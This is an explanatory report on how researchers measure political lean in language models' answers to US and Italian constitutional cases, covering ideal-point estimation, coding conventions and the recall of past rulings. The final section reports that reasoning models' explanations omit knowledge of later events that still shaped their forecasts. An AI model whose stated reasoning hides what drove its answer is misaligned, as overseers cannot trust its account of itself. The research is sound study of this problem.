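# Ideological lean in language models' answers to contested constitutional questions

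## What is a contested constitutional question, and what counts as a political lean in an answer?

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in prose. People ask them legal questions, including what a constitution means, and researchers have started to ask whether the answers favour one side of politics. Most of that research concerns the United States and its Supreme Court, so its findings may not hold for countries whose courts reason differently or where "liberal" and "conservative" mean different things.

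A contested constitutional question is one about a constitution's meaning on which competent lawyers, and usually the judges themselves, disagree. Whether the US Constitution protects a right to abortion is probably the best-known example. The dispute is about the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids the states to take away a person's liberty without "due process of law", and "liberty" can be read in many ways. By contrast, nobody disputes the minimum age for a senator, because the Constitution states it as thirty years. A model that answers "twenty-five" has made a factual error.

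### How the Supreme Court decides

The Supreme Court has nine justices, who are appointed by the President, confirmed by the Senate, and typically serve for life. According to the U.S. Courts guide *Supreme Court Procedures*, the Court receives more than 7,000 requests for review a year and grants a small fraction of them, usually where a case could matter nationally or where lower federal courts have reached conflicting results. Four justices must vote to take a case. Because of this filter, a test that uses Supreme Court cases will include few easy questions, though the justices still decide some cases unanimously.

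After reading the briefs and hearing oral argument, the justices meet alone, speak in order of seniority and vote. One justice in the majority writes the opinion of the Court. A justice who agrees with the outcome but not the reasons may write a concurring opinion, and justices who disagree with the outcome may dissent. If a vacancy or an absence leads to a tie, the lower court's ruling stands.

A decision's holding is the rule of law it establishes. Earlier holdings form precedent, which courts treat as a reason, often a binding one, for later decisions. Lawyers call the practice of standing by precedent *stare decisis*. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's holdings, but the Supreme Court can overrule its own.

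In January 1973 the Supreme Court decided the abortion case *Roe v. Wade* by seven votes to two. Harry Blackmun wrote the opinion, and Byron White and William Rehnquist dissented, according to the civics site Annenberg Classroom. At the time, Texas prohibited abortion except to save the woman's life. The Court held, in the National Constitution Center's summary, that a right of privacy inherent in the Due Process Clause protects a woman's choice to have an abortion, within limits that tighten as pregnancy advances. The main limit came at viability, when a fetus can survive outside the womb. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) the Court kept that central holding but replaced the rest of Roe's scheme with a looser test based on whether a law placed an "undue burden" on the choice.

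On 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* and *Casey*, removed the constitutional right to abortion, and returned its regulation to elected legislatures. The case concerned a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after fifteen weeks, well before viability. Two lower courts had applied those precedents and ruled against the state, but the justices upheld the ban. The text of the Fourteenth Amendment was the same as when the Court decided *Roe* in 1973, and had not changed since the states ratified it in 1868.

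In Dobbs, six justices voted to uphold the fifteen-week abortion ban, but only five voted to overrule Roe. Chief Justice John Roberts would have dropped the viability line and upheld the ban without deciding whether any right to abortion remained. A record that lists only the side each justice took puts Roberts with the majority and omits this difference. Republican presidents had appointed all six, and Democratic presidents had appointed the three dissenters, so the judgment was a party-line split, a decision in which justices divide by the party of the president who appointed them. Roe was not a party-line split. Richard Nixon, a Republican, had appointed its author and one of its two dissenters, and John F. Kennedy, a Democrat, had appointed the other dissenter.

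### Methods of reading a constitution

Originalism is the view that a constitutional provision keeps the meaning it had at its adoption. The Dobbs majority used a closely related test, asking whether a right that the text does not mention is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". It concluded that a right to abortion is not, chiefly because three-quarters of the states made abortion a crime at every stage of pregnancy when the Fourteenth Amendment took effect. The test is broader than textbook originalism, since the majority also drew on English common law and on state laws of the twentieth century.

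Living constitutionalism is the view that the application or meaning of a provision may develop with circumstances and values. The three dissenters, whose opinion appears at length in the National Constitution Center's *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization (2022)*, argued that the framers wrote in general terms so that rights could evolve. Their best example was interracial marriage. The generation that ratified the Fourteenth Amendment did not think it protected such marriages, yet the Court held in 1967 that it does, and hardly anyone now wants that ruling undone. The dissenters agreed with the majority on the central historical point, that there was no nationwide right to end a pregnancy in 1868. The two sides argued over some of the older history, but more facts about 1868 would not have settled the case, because they disagreed about what role those facts should play in interpreting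 the Constitution.

When people have relied on a precedent, a judge has a reason to keep it even if it was doubtful at the start. The dissenters found this reason decisive because people had arranged their lives around Roe for half a century and, the dissenters thought, only the Court's membership had changed. The majority replied that precedent is "not an inexorable command" and binds least in constitutional cases, where legislators cannot easily correct a judicial mistake (a reason the opinion's summary leaves unstated). The majority weighed five factors, including how badly Roe had erred, how sound its reasoning was and whether judges could apply its rules consistently.

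Formalism is the habit of deciding by the stated rule, whether it comes from a text or an earlier case, without adjusting for sympathy or consequences. It can accompany any of these methods. No method belongs permanently to one political side. Until June 2022, a judge who followed precedent on abortion reached the result that liberals wanted, whereas following precedent now produces the result that conservatives wanted.

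### How a vote gets a political label

Political scientists usually count votes with the *Supreme Court Database* (Spaeth, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which Harold Spaeth began in the 1980s. It covers the Court's terms from 1946 to 2024. Coders mark each decision as liberal, conservative or unspecifiable, and a vote's direction is only the label that the coding rules give it.

The Supreme Court Database's *Decision Direction* classifies a ruling for a person accused of a crime as liberal and a ruling for a taxpayer against the federal government as conservative. For abortion, it lists "pro-female" as liberal, which makes Roe a liberal decision and Dobbs a conservative one. These labels match ordinary usage, but they depend on the issue under which a coder files the case. A decision for a newspaper is liberal if the newspaper wins on free-speech grounds but conservative if it defeats an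 antitrust claim. The database's documentation gives the example of a 1974 case in which a health inspector had entered a company's land without a warrant to check its smoke. The Court found no violation of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. That ruling is conservative if filed under search and seizure and liberal if filed under natural resources.

In a more recent case, *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, with the six conservative justices in the majority and the three liberals in dissent, as PolitiFact reported. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the database codes the decision as liberal because an individual won against the government. If so, a model that sided with the liberal justices would count as conservative under that coding.

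The coder's expectations can also influence which issue code a case receives. A paper whose abstract appeared on the political science site Good Authority compared cases that offered coders similar choices of issue. It found that cases tended to receive the issue code that led to the direction people would expect from the Court of the day. Shapiro, in *Coding Complexity*, recoded a random sample of recent cases and found that the database omits significant information about law and doctrine. The codes are still the best common measure available, and many odd codings probably average out over hundreds of cases. For a single case, or a small set from one area of law, a careful reader would check the label against the opinion.

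Language models can apply codes of this kind fairly well. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to label about 440,000 published opinions of the US Courts of Appeals, the federal courts just below the Supreme Court. The model extracted the area of law, the interest at stake, which side had appealed, and whether the court affirmed or reversed. A short program then used these facts to look up whether the ruling was liberal or conservative. If a taxpayer appeals and the court reverses, for example, the taxpayer has won, so the ruling is coded conservative. They didn't ask the model directly whether a ruling was liberal because that question drew inconsistent answers in some cases, such as an environmental group's challenge to a government regulation, where a win for either side sounds liberal.

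This procedure matched the human label in 82% of about 20,700 hand-coded cases. An earlier machine-learning attempt had reached 62%. Agreement was lower, at 74%, when the model followed the Supreme Court Database's rules, partly because those rules leave whole categories of cases without a direction. Agreement also varied by subject. It was 93% in criminal cases but only about 72% in First Amendment cases, which are closer to contested constitutional questions. Errors at that rate make a measurement of lean less precise if they fall evenly on both sides, and can create or hide a lean if they fall mostly on one.

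### Deciding, reporting and predicting

A model that labels rulings correctly can apply the convention, but that doesn't show which side it would take. Studies that try to find out often fail to distinguish three tasks: deciding a case (how the dispute ought to end under the constitution), reporting current law (what courts now hold), and predicting how particular justices will vote.

Suppose that in the spring of 2022, after the oral argument in Dobbs and before the ruling, someone had asked one model about Mississippi's fifteen-week ban:

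- **Reporting the law**, the model should have answered that the ban was invalid, because Roe and Casey stopped states from forbidding abortion before viability.
- **Deciding the case**, it might have found the historical argument persuasive, upheld the ban and overruled Roe.
- **Predicting Roberts's vote**, it might have answered that he would uphold the ban without overruling Roe entirely.

These answers differ, but the model has not contradicted itself. The Court's ruling in June changed the correct report of the law. The model's own decision did not have to change, just as losing did not persuade the dissenting justices. A model that agreed with the dissenters could accurately report that the Constitution confers no right to abortion under current law, and still decide that it should.

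The tasks also need different marking. An examiner can draw up an answer key from the holdings for a report of current law, and from the justices' votes for a prediction. There is no key that all sides accept for deciding a contested case, and using the Court's ruling as one is itself a controversial choice. Predictions can also be scored for directional error, which is whether a wrong forecast was too liberal or too conservative. For example, someone who expected Roberts to vote against the Mississippi law erred in the liberal direction.

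The wording of a prompt can change which task a model performs. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to take the role of a Supreme Court justice and rule on real cases. A model could treat that as a request to give its best legal judgement or to imitate the current Court. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe their results as the positions a model expresses in a given role and make no claim about underlying beliefs.

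A model asked about a past case may also recall the outcome from its training instead of reasoning its way to it. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from large amounts of text, which can include court opinions and commentary on them. Post-training, the later stages, turns that model into an assistant, often using people's ratings of its answers. A lean could come from pretraining or post-training.

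### Lean as a comparison

Lean is a systematic tendency of a model's answers in one direction, measured against a stated comparison. Many studies use the term "political bias" instead. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that bias in statistics is the gap between an estimate and the truth. Applied to politics, the word implies a true or neutral position from which a model departs, but nobody has defined one. On abortion, it is hard even to imagine what that position would be. The Dobbs majority thought that leaving the matter to voters was neutral, while the dissenters thought the ruling erased the woman's interest and recognised only the state's.

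An even split between liberal and conservative answers is not a neutral point either. By Common Dreams' count, 53.2% of the decisions with a liberal or conservative direction under Chief Justice Roberts, up to mid-2024, were conservative, compared with 32.8% under Earl Warren, who led the Court from 1953 to 1969. A model that split its decisions evenly on each set of cases would look about three percentage points more liberal than the Roberts Court and seventeen points more conservative than the Warren Court.

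A claim of lean therefore needs a stated comparison, because common comparisons can give different results for the same answers. Researchers often compare models with the justices by estimating an ideal point, a position on a left-right scale inferred from a pattern of votes. They compare models with the public by putting survey questions to both models and voters, and with current law by counting departures from existing holdings. A model that today decides in favour of a constitutional right to abortion leans liberal compared with current law and the Dobbs majority, but not compared with the three dissenters. Averages can also mislead, because a model that gives strongly liberal answers on one topic and strongly conservative answers on another can appear moderate overall.

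The remaining comparison is between the model's own answers. A mirror-image pair is two cases that are alike in every legally relevant respect but swap the political identity of the parties or causes. For example, police might arrest an anti-abortion protester outside a clinic in one case and an abortion-rights protester outside a church in the other, under the same ordinance and for the same conduct. If a model regularly protects one speaker and not the other, it has a lean, regardless of which justices or opinion poll it is compared with. Equal treatment doesn't rule out a lean, because a model could treat both sides of every such pair the same and still side with liberals or conservatives on whether the Constitution protects abortion at all, a question for which it is difficult to construct a mirror image.

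## On which side do models come down when asked to decide Supreme Court cases?

When Aldahoul and colleagues placed language models on the same left-right scale as the justices, the models were to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two Republican appointees who have often held the deciding vote. Yet most of the models agreed about as often with Republican appointees as with Democratic ones. Together, these results suggest that models probably fall between the Court's two blocs, to the left of its recent centre.

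The 2026 revision of the comparison covers 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. Aldahoul and colleagues prompted each of 40 models to "pretend you are a U.S. Supreme Court judge" and choose one of two sides. They then combined the models' answers with the votes of the 16 justices who sat during those years in one table, with a row for each justice or model and a column for each case.

Judges can send a case back on a narrow point or accept a result for their own reasons, but a model forced to choose between two sides cannot. The models could not, for instance, take Roberts's middle position in Dobbs.

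### How votes become positions

Counting liberal votes would be the simplest way to compare models with justices, but the count depends on how coders label each case. Political scientists often estimate ideal points instead. Martin and Quinn (2002) did this for the justices who served between 1953 and 1999 in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*. They assumed that justices have policy preferences and let each justice's position drift over time. Aldahoul and colleagues use a simpler version, with one fixed position for each justice and model. This method assigns a language model a position whether or not it has anything like a preference.

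The method is a one-dimensional item response model. Psychologists use the same mathematics to infer a student's ability from right and wrong answers. As MCMCpack's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo for One Dimensional Item Response Theory Model* explains, each vote depends on a hidden score, which combines the voter's position, two features of the case and some random error. If the score is above zero, the voter chooses side 1. The random error follows a standard bell curve, so the probability that respondent i votes for side 1 in case j is

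Φ(βⱼθᵢ − αⱼ)

The symbols mean the following:

- θᵢ (theta) is the respondent's ideal point. Higher values are more conservative.
- βⱼ (beta) measures how sharply the case separates left from right. If it is positive, conservatives tend to choose side 1. If it is negative, liberals do. If it is close to zero, a voter's politics hardly matter.
- αⱼ (alpha) measures how hard it is to vote for side 1 regardless of politics. A strongly negative value means that almost everyone votes for side 1.
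- Φ (phi) converts the result into a probability. A value of zero becomes 50%, positive values become more than 50% and negative values become less.

Two invented cases illustrate the calculation. Case A divides people politically, with a beta of 1 and an alpha of 0.2. Case B is lopsided and hardly political, with a beta of 0.1 and an alpha of −1. For a conservative at +1, case A gives 1 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the probability of a vote for side 1 is Φ(0.8), or about 79%. The same formula gives the other probabilities.

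| Respondent | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal (θ = −1) | 12% | 82% |
| Centrist (θ = 0) | 42% | 84% |
| Conservative (θ = +1) | 79% | 86% |

Researchers know the votes and have to infer the positions from them. A vote for side 1 in case A is about seven times as likely from the conservative as from the liberal, so it is good evidence of where a voter stands. The same vote in case B is almost no evidence. Researchers don't know in advance which cases resemble A and which resemble B, so the software estimates the positions and the features of the cases together. It starts with rough guesses, then redraws each set of values based on the others, thousands of times. By default, it also assumes that a respondent is near zero until the votes provide evidence otherwise.

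Votes alone cannot show which end of the scale is conservative, because reversing the sign of every theta and every beta would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore use Antonin Scalia to mark the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg to mark the liberal end. The Supreme Court example in the MCMCpack documentation uses the same two justices and requires only that Scalia's position be positive and Ginsburg's negative. Under that rule, other justices can be more extreme than these two, so Clarence Thomas could come out to the right of Scalia.

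This method avoids some of the problems with ideological labels. The Supreme Court Database may label *Trump v. United States* a liberal decision, but under this method a respondent who votes with the three dissenters looks more like them, regardless of the label.

### Left of Roberts, but close to both parties' appointees

Every model in the published chart is to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. The other measure is how often a model's votes match those of each party's appointees. Most models agree with Democratic and Republican appointees about equally often.

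Both can be true because the gap between the blocs is wide. Suppose, using invented positions, that the Democratic appointees stand at −1, most Republican appointees at +1, and Roberts and Kennedy at +0.5. A model at zero is to the left of Roberts and Kennedy but to the right of every Democratic appointee, and would agree with the two blocs at similar rates. Being to the left of Roberts therefore doesn't make a model close to Ginsburg. An earlier version of the paper described most models as "quite moderate" compared with the justices, and strikingly liberal only compared with voters.

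Agreement rates also understate political differences because they weight every case equally. When the justices are unanimous, a model agrees either with both parties' appointees or with neither. For example, a model might decide 100 cases, 50 of them unanimous and 50 split along party lines. If it joins the Court in 40 of the unanimous cases and sides with the Democratic appointees in 30 of the splits, it agrees with Democratic appointees 70 times and with Republican appointees 60 times. That difference looks small, although the model takes the liberal side in 60% of the cases that divide the parties. The item response model gives more weight to cases that separate left from right, so it can detect a lean that agreement rates partly hide.

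The party of the appointing president is also a rough guide to a justice's votes. John Paul Stevens and David Souter, both Republican appointees, usually voted with the liberals. A model that agrees with either of them is counted as agreeing with a Republican appointee, so a left-leaning model looks more balanced than it is. This affects only the early cases, since Souter retired in 2009 and Stevens in 2010.

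A model may also land near the middle of the scale because its votes don't follow the left-right division very closely, so no position fits them well. In the earlier version, Aldahoul and colleagues measured how much each respondent's votes varied between the liberal and the conservative side. Most models varied more than even the least consistent justice, and they varied more on Supreme Court cases than on bills in Congress. (On survey questions, the few models they tested before post-training were even more mixed.) Because the middle on this Court is to the left of Roberts and Kennedy, some models may appear mildly liberal only because their votes are erratic.

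### How much weight the placement can bear

The paper's main weakness as evidence about constitutional law is its choice of cases. Many of the 1,749 cases are statutory, meaning they are decided on the wording of an act of Congress and not on the Constitution. A model might side with conservative justices on the bankruptcy code and with liberal ones on the Fourteenth Amendment. The paper's supplement does not report the constitutional cases separately or divide the court votes by issue.

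The supplement does divide answers to policy surveys by issue, but those results are a weak basis for guessing how a model would decide a case on the same issue. On its scale, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. On abortion questions from a 2022 survey of American voters, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored −0.34, which is more liberal than the average strong Democrat, and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.70. The median voter scored 0.26. On the 2024 edition's abortion questions, GPT-4o's score barely changed, but Claude's fell to −0.21. Each edition had only six abortion questions, so a different answer to one or two of them can change a model's score a lot. Even a stable score would not show how a model reads the Constitution, because someone can want abortion to be legal and still think, as the Dobbs majority did, that the Constitution leaves the matter to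 legislatures.

The table of votes also has none from the justices for 305 of the cases, about one in six. These cases can show how models differ from one another, but they provide no direct evidence of whether a model sides with Scalia or with Ginsburg.

Models also outnumber justices in the rest of the table. A full bench has nine members, so where all 40 models answered, they cast about four-fifths of the votes in a case. The software uses all the votes to estimate how sharply each case separates left from right, so the scale depends partly on disagreements among language models, which may have nothing to do with American politics. A cleaner procedure would estimate the features of each case from the justices' votes alone, then place the models on that scale. If the models still came out to the left of Roberts and Kennedy, the finding would be much stronger.

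Some of the models that appear most liberal are very small, and one is sensitive to the order of the answers in a prompt. Such models are poor evidence about the systems most people use. A model's size can also reverse the result. On bills in Congress, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was closer to the Democrats, while the 70-billion-parameter version was closer to the Republicans.

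The court votes are fairly stable in other respects. Aldahoul and colleagues measured the consistency of 31 models with kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When they repeated the court questions with the answers in the same order, every model scored at least 0.94. When they shuffled the answers, scores ranged from 0.73 for Mistral Nemo to 0.99 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and five models fell below 0.8. Answer order therefore affects some models' votes but doesn't explain the overall pattern.

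Llama 3.2 1B's stable score on court cases looks suspicious. The model, which has only about a billion parameters, scored 0.96 after shuffling, yet it did no better than chance on the 2022 survey questions and on bills. Such a small model seems unlikely to have firmer views about law than about policy. A fixed habit, such as usually siding with the party that brought the appeal, could also produce steady answers.

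A Swiss experiment shows that a model's habit of favoring one answer can easily look like ideology. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine models the official booklets for 48 Swiss federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. Two of the models voted No on 83% to 94% of the proposals, regardless of political direction, so they would have looked conservative on a set of mostly left-wing proposals and liberal on a set of mostly right-wing ones. The models' measured positions also differed between these votes and an abstract political questionnaire. Some models answered differently depending on the language of the question, with consistency across languages ranging from 50% to 98%. The experiment did not involve courts, but a habit of favoring one answer could also be mistaken for ideology when a model must choose between two litigants.

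Prompt wording is a bigger worry than answer order because the main tests of rewording used survey questions, not court cases. In those tests, Aldahoul and colleagues compared each model's original answers with its answers to altered prompts. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77 after minor rewording, 0.72 when the instruction to pretend was removed, and 0.62 when the prompt asked for an answer as a language model. These averages exclude models that often failed to give a usable answer. Including those models and counting refusals as a separate response lowers the last figure to 0.53.

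These figures don't show how far the court positions would move if the prompt didn't mention a judge. The role may well matter more in law than in a survey, because a judge is supposed to follow precedent and text, while a voter can simply state a preference. A model's recall of past outcomes could also pull its votes towards the Court's majority.

### An earlier test with Italian cases

An older and much smaller study looks at the Italian Constitutional Court. In *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, Bignotti and Camassa (2024) tested one model, an April 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, on 17 of that court's rulings from 1975 to 2023. All concerned what the paper calls bioethics: abortion, fertility treatment, embryo research, the end of life and the legal parents of a child. In Italy, a judge hearing an ordinary case can refer a doubt about a law to the Constitutional Court. An applicant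 then argues that the law is unconstitutional, the State usually appears to defend it, and the Court decides.

Bignotti and Camassa compared arguments instead of votes. They had GPT-4 summarise what the applicant, the State and the Court had argued in each ruling under each article of the constitution. They checked the summaries by hand and found them mostly sound, although in one case the model had completely misrepresented the applicant. They then gave GPT-4 a description of each case and asked for its own position, five times per ruling. Because the official description sometimes hinted at the parties' views, they repeated this step with a shorter description containing only the basic facts and the constitutional question.

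To measure how close two arguments were, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Ordinary embedding models group texts by subject, so two lawyers who disagree about the same embryo law would appear close together. Bignotti and Camassa therefore labelled pairs of arguments as agreeing or opposing, and trained the program to move the first kind together and the second kind apart. They then calculated the cosine distance between GPT-4's argument and each party's. For two vectors A and B it is

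1 − (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1.

"Founded" means the Court accepted the challenge to the law, and "inadmissible" means it did not reach the merits. With the full description of the case, the average distances were as follows.

| Court's verdict | Distance from applicant | Distance from Court | Distance from State |
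|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Partly founded | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Inadmissible | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Unfounded | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

GPT-4 was closest to the applicant and furthest from the State, whatever the Court had decided. When the Court rejected a challenge, it moved away from both the applicant and the model, which stayed close to each other. The order of closeness was the same in all five rounds and with both descriptions. If the model had simply been repeating remembered outcomes, it should have moved towards the Court when the applicant lost.

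Bignotti and Camassa conclude that GPT-4 favoured progressive readings of the constitution, because the applicants usually took the most progressive position. They also found GPT-4's arguments one-sided. On embryo research, for example, the model gave no weight to the protection of embryos. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it pressed the model to take a single definite position.

The distances fit that conclusion, but the progressive party in these cases was nearly always the one challenging the law, so a model with a general tendency to find laws unconstitutional would produce much the same table, whatever its politics. The prompts may have encouraged such a tendency, because even the shorter description framed the constitutional question as the challenger did and omitted the State's reply. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which conservatives challenge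 a progressive law, such as a doctor's religious objection to a duty to assist with abortions.

Some cases in the set have no obvious progressive side. In 2023, the Court ruled on whether a man could withdraw his consent to fertility treatment after the egg had been fertilised. Supporters of personal autonomy could argue for either the man or the woman.

The distances are better for ranking the parties than for measuring how far apart they are. Bignotti and Camassa trained the embedding model on arguments from the same 17 rulings to push opposing arguments apart, so part of the large gap between GPT-4 and the State comes from the training. GPT-4 also wrote all of the summaries. They point out that this makes differences of style an unlikely explanation, but it also means that they compared the model's position with its own account of what each party argued.

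The study presents its claims as local and did not test how small changes to the prompt would affect the answers. It is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers one superseded model and one area of law. Little comparable work seems to exist on other constitutional courts, so it is not yet clear whether the American pattern holds elsewhere.

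## Are models deciding past cases or remembering how they came out?

A published case is a poor test of a model's own judgement, because a model that "votes" in a case from 2015 may only be repeating the majority's decision. This doubt applies to most of the votes that Aldahoul and colleagues collected, since their cases go back to 2006.

Recall is also hard to distinguish from following precedent. Once the Court has ruled, its answer is the law, so a model that applies the law will give the same answer as one that only recalls the outcome. For example, either model would uphold Mississippi's ban if asked to decide Dobbs today.

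### A prediction test with the judge removed

The most telling evidence comes from LePhilBench, a test built for another purpose. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it to examine whether models can predict how a judge will rule from that judge's general view of law. The test draws on 489 cases that the Roberts Court decided between December 2005 and June 2025. Each case has exactly one opinion of the Court and one dissent, which give opposing answers from judges who worked with the same materials.

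The test set started from the five latest opinions for the Court and five latest dissents by each of the eleven justices who had written the most opinions. That made 110 cases and 220 opinions. A law professor helped design fourteen questions about legal philosophy, such as whether an opinion follows a law's text or its purpose. Three law-trained annotators answered all fourteen for every opinion. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.474. They agreed least on whether an opinion favoured formal or substantive equality and whether it was conservative or liberal in the modern American sense.

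Zheng and colleagues used the annotators' labels mainly to check how well models read the opinions. For the prediction task, models labelled each judge's earlier opinions, and the researchers averaged those labels into a profile of fourteen numbers. A model then received the facts of a case, a yes-or-no legal question and the profile, and predicted the judge's answer. The prompt left out the judge's name and which side the judge had taken.

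As a control, they removed the profile, so the model had to predict the answer of a justice about whom it knew nothing. Each case appears twice in the test, once for the author of the Court's opinion and once for the dissenter. Their answers are opposite and the prompts are identical, so accuracy across the two must average 50%. What matters is which side the model picks. Ten models from 2026 gave these results on average:

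| Information about the judge | Correct for the Court's author | Correct for the dissenter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Anonymous profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

The models clearly got information from the profile. If it had only made them less likely to give the Court's answer, they would have abandoned that answer equally often for both judges, and overall accuracy would have stayed at 50%. But when the profile described a dissenter, the models still gave the Court's answer about 60% of the time.

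### Why models chose the Court's side

Zheng and colleagues explain the result without a profile by saying that the models "mostly recall" the Court's judgment. They point out that always giving the more common answer, yes or no, would have matched the Court in only 57.3% of cases. According to Digital Trends' *Machine learning algorithm can accurately predict Supreme Court outcomes*, a forecasting program that predates today's language models correctly predicted 70.2% of the Court's decisions over two centuries. The two sets of cases differ a lot, but 90.9% on cases that split the justices is high for a forecast.

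For a rough estimate, suppose a model either remembers a case's outcome or guesses. To reach 90.9%, it must remember about 82% of the cases if its guesses are right half the time, or about 70% if they are as good as the older program's.

The differences between models are also consistent with their remembering outcomes. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max matched the Court in 92% of cases, Qwen3.7 Plus in 85% and Qwen3.7 Flash in 77%. Larger models tend to memorise more, and the names suggest that Max is the largest and Flash the smallest, though Alibaba has not published their sizes. The stronger models may also match the Court more often because they are better at law.

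The wording of the questions might also favour the majority, although Zheng and colleagues don't propose this explanation. The facts and original questions come from Oyez, a website that summarises Supreme Court cases, and a writer who knows the result may stress the facts that mattered to the winning side. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how badly a legal test can be distorted when its text gives away the answer. In one task, models had to classify Dutch court texts as one of two types of document. A simple keyword search got 96% right, against 50% for guessing, because the text often named the type. When Ovcharov hid the telltale words, one model's score fell from 100% to 52%. A leak in a summary of facts would be subtler, and nobody seems to have checked the LePhilBench questions for one.

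The majority might also have had the stronger argument, but the models saw neither opinion and would have had to reconstruct the argument from a short summary. And it would be surprising if the better argument had won nine times in ten when experienced judges disagreed.

Ordinary forecasting is a more serious rival explanation. A model that knows the Court has a conservative majority can often guess the result without remembering the case. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) found that regularities like this accounted for much of models' accuracy in forecasting the Court's 2025 term. The prompt also encourages forecasting, because it asks for an unnamed justice's answer, and most justices are usually in the majority.

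Recall is still the most likely main cause, but the 90.9% figure doesn't measure how often models would copy the Court if asked to decide cases themselves. Recalling the result can improve a model's prediction, but is less useful when the model is asked for its own judgement. In Bignotti and Camassa's Italian experiment, GPT-4 kept siding with the challengers even in cases they had lost, so recall evidently doesn't determine every decision.

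### How much case law models remember

*Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski, 2025) tested how well models could name the topic of a decision from the text of its opinion. It used 8,419 decisions, sorted into either 15 broad topics or 279 narrow ones. A DeepSeek model got 82% right on the broad topics and 62% on the narrow ones, about the same as a much smaller model trained on legal text. Despite its title, the study doesn't test whether models remember who won, because they were given the opinions and asked about the subject.

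*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) offers better evidence. Demir showed models only the citation of an American case, the reference lawyers use to look it up, and asked which of five holdings belonged to it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74.4% of the time, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini 34.7%. The strongest models have clearly learned a lot of case law.

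Demir also tested whether models depend on that knowledge. In the ordinary task, a model reads a passage from a later opinion that cites the case, then picks the holding. Demir replaced the case names and citations in the passage with fictitious ones, which lowered the models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, had introduced this check and found that GPT-4o kept 88% of its answers, though Arvin calls the result "not conclusive".

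These results are less reassuring for contested constitutional questions. A passage that cites a case usually contains enough clues for a model to identify the holding without remembering it. The facts of a contested case don't settle the answer, so a model has more room to rely on its memory of the outcome. Changing the names won't hide a landmark case, because the facts identify it. For example, a fifteen-week abortion ban before the Supreme Court is recognisable as Dobbs even if the clinic is renamed.

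### What recall does to a measured lean

Recall pulls a model's measured votes towards the rulings it remembers. In a simple model, let r be the share of cases in which the model repeats a remembered ruling, c the share of those rulings that are conservative, and m the share of conservative votes it would cast on its own judgement. Then

measured conservative share = r × c + (1 − r) × m

Suppose a model's own judgements would be conservative 40% of the time, and it repeats the remembered ruling in 60% of cases. Using Common Dreams' figures for the two Courts, and assuming that the model remembers liberal and conservative rulings equally well, its votes would look like this:

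| | Roberts Court cases | Warren Court cases |
|---|---|---|
| Court's conservative rulings | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| Model's own judgement | 40% | 40% |
| Model's measured votes | 47.9% | 35.7% |

Remembering outcomes makes a model look more conservative than it is on Roberts Court cases and more liberal than it is on Warren Court cases. It also makes models look more alike. Two models whose own judgements differed by 20 points would differ by only 8 in their measured votes.

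On the Roberts Court's cases, this hypothetical model is 13.2 points more liberal than the Court in its own judgement, but only 5.3 points more liberal in its votes. Recall spread evenly across cases shrinks the model's measured lean relative to the Court but doesn't reverse it. A model that always copied the majority would probably land near the justices who often cast the deciding vote, such as Roberts and Kennedy. Recall alone therefore doesn't easily explain why Aldahoul and colleagues found every charted model to the left of those two, and it may have made the gap look smaller than it is.

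That argument weakens if models remember one side's victories better. The 1967 ruling on interracial marriage is far more famous than most decisions of its time, and a model that remembered mainly celebrated liberal rulings would look liberal even on a set of mostly conservative decisions. Memory can also push a model away from the original majority's answer, since a model asked to decide Roe may remember that the Court overruled it in 2022.

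### Ways to reduce the problem

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. Zheng and colleagues forbade any use of the actual opinion or outcome in both versions of their prompt, with and without a profile. Even so, models without a profile gave the Court's answer nine times in ten. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested such instructions on nine models and 477 forecasting questions about general events. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then compared forecasts of events that the models could have read about with forecasts of events after their training. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy. On politics and geopolitics it closed only a third, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

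Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it remembered the outcome. Models trained to reason almost never mentioned later events in their explanations, yet knowledge of those events improved their forecasts more than it improved other models' forecasts. An explanation of a Supreme Court vote that never mentions the real ruling is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

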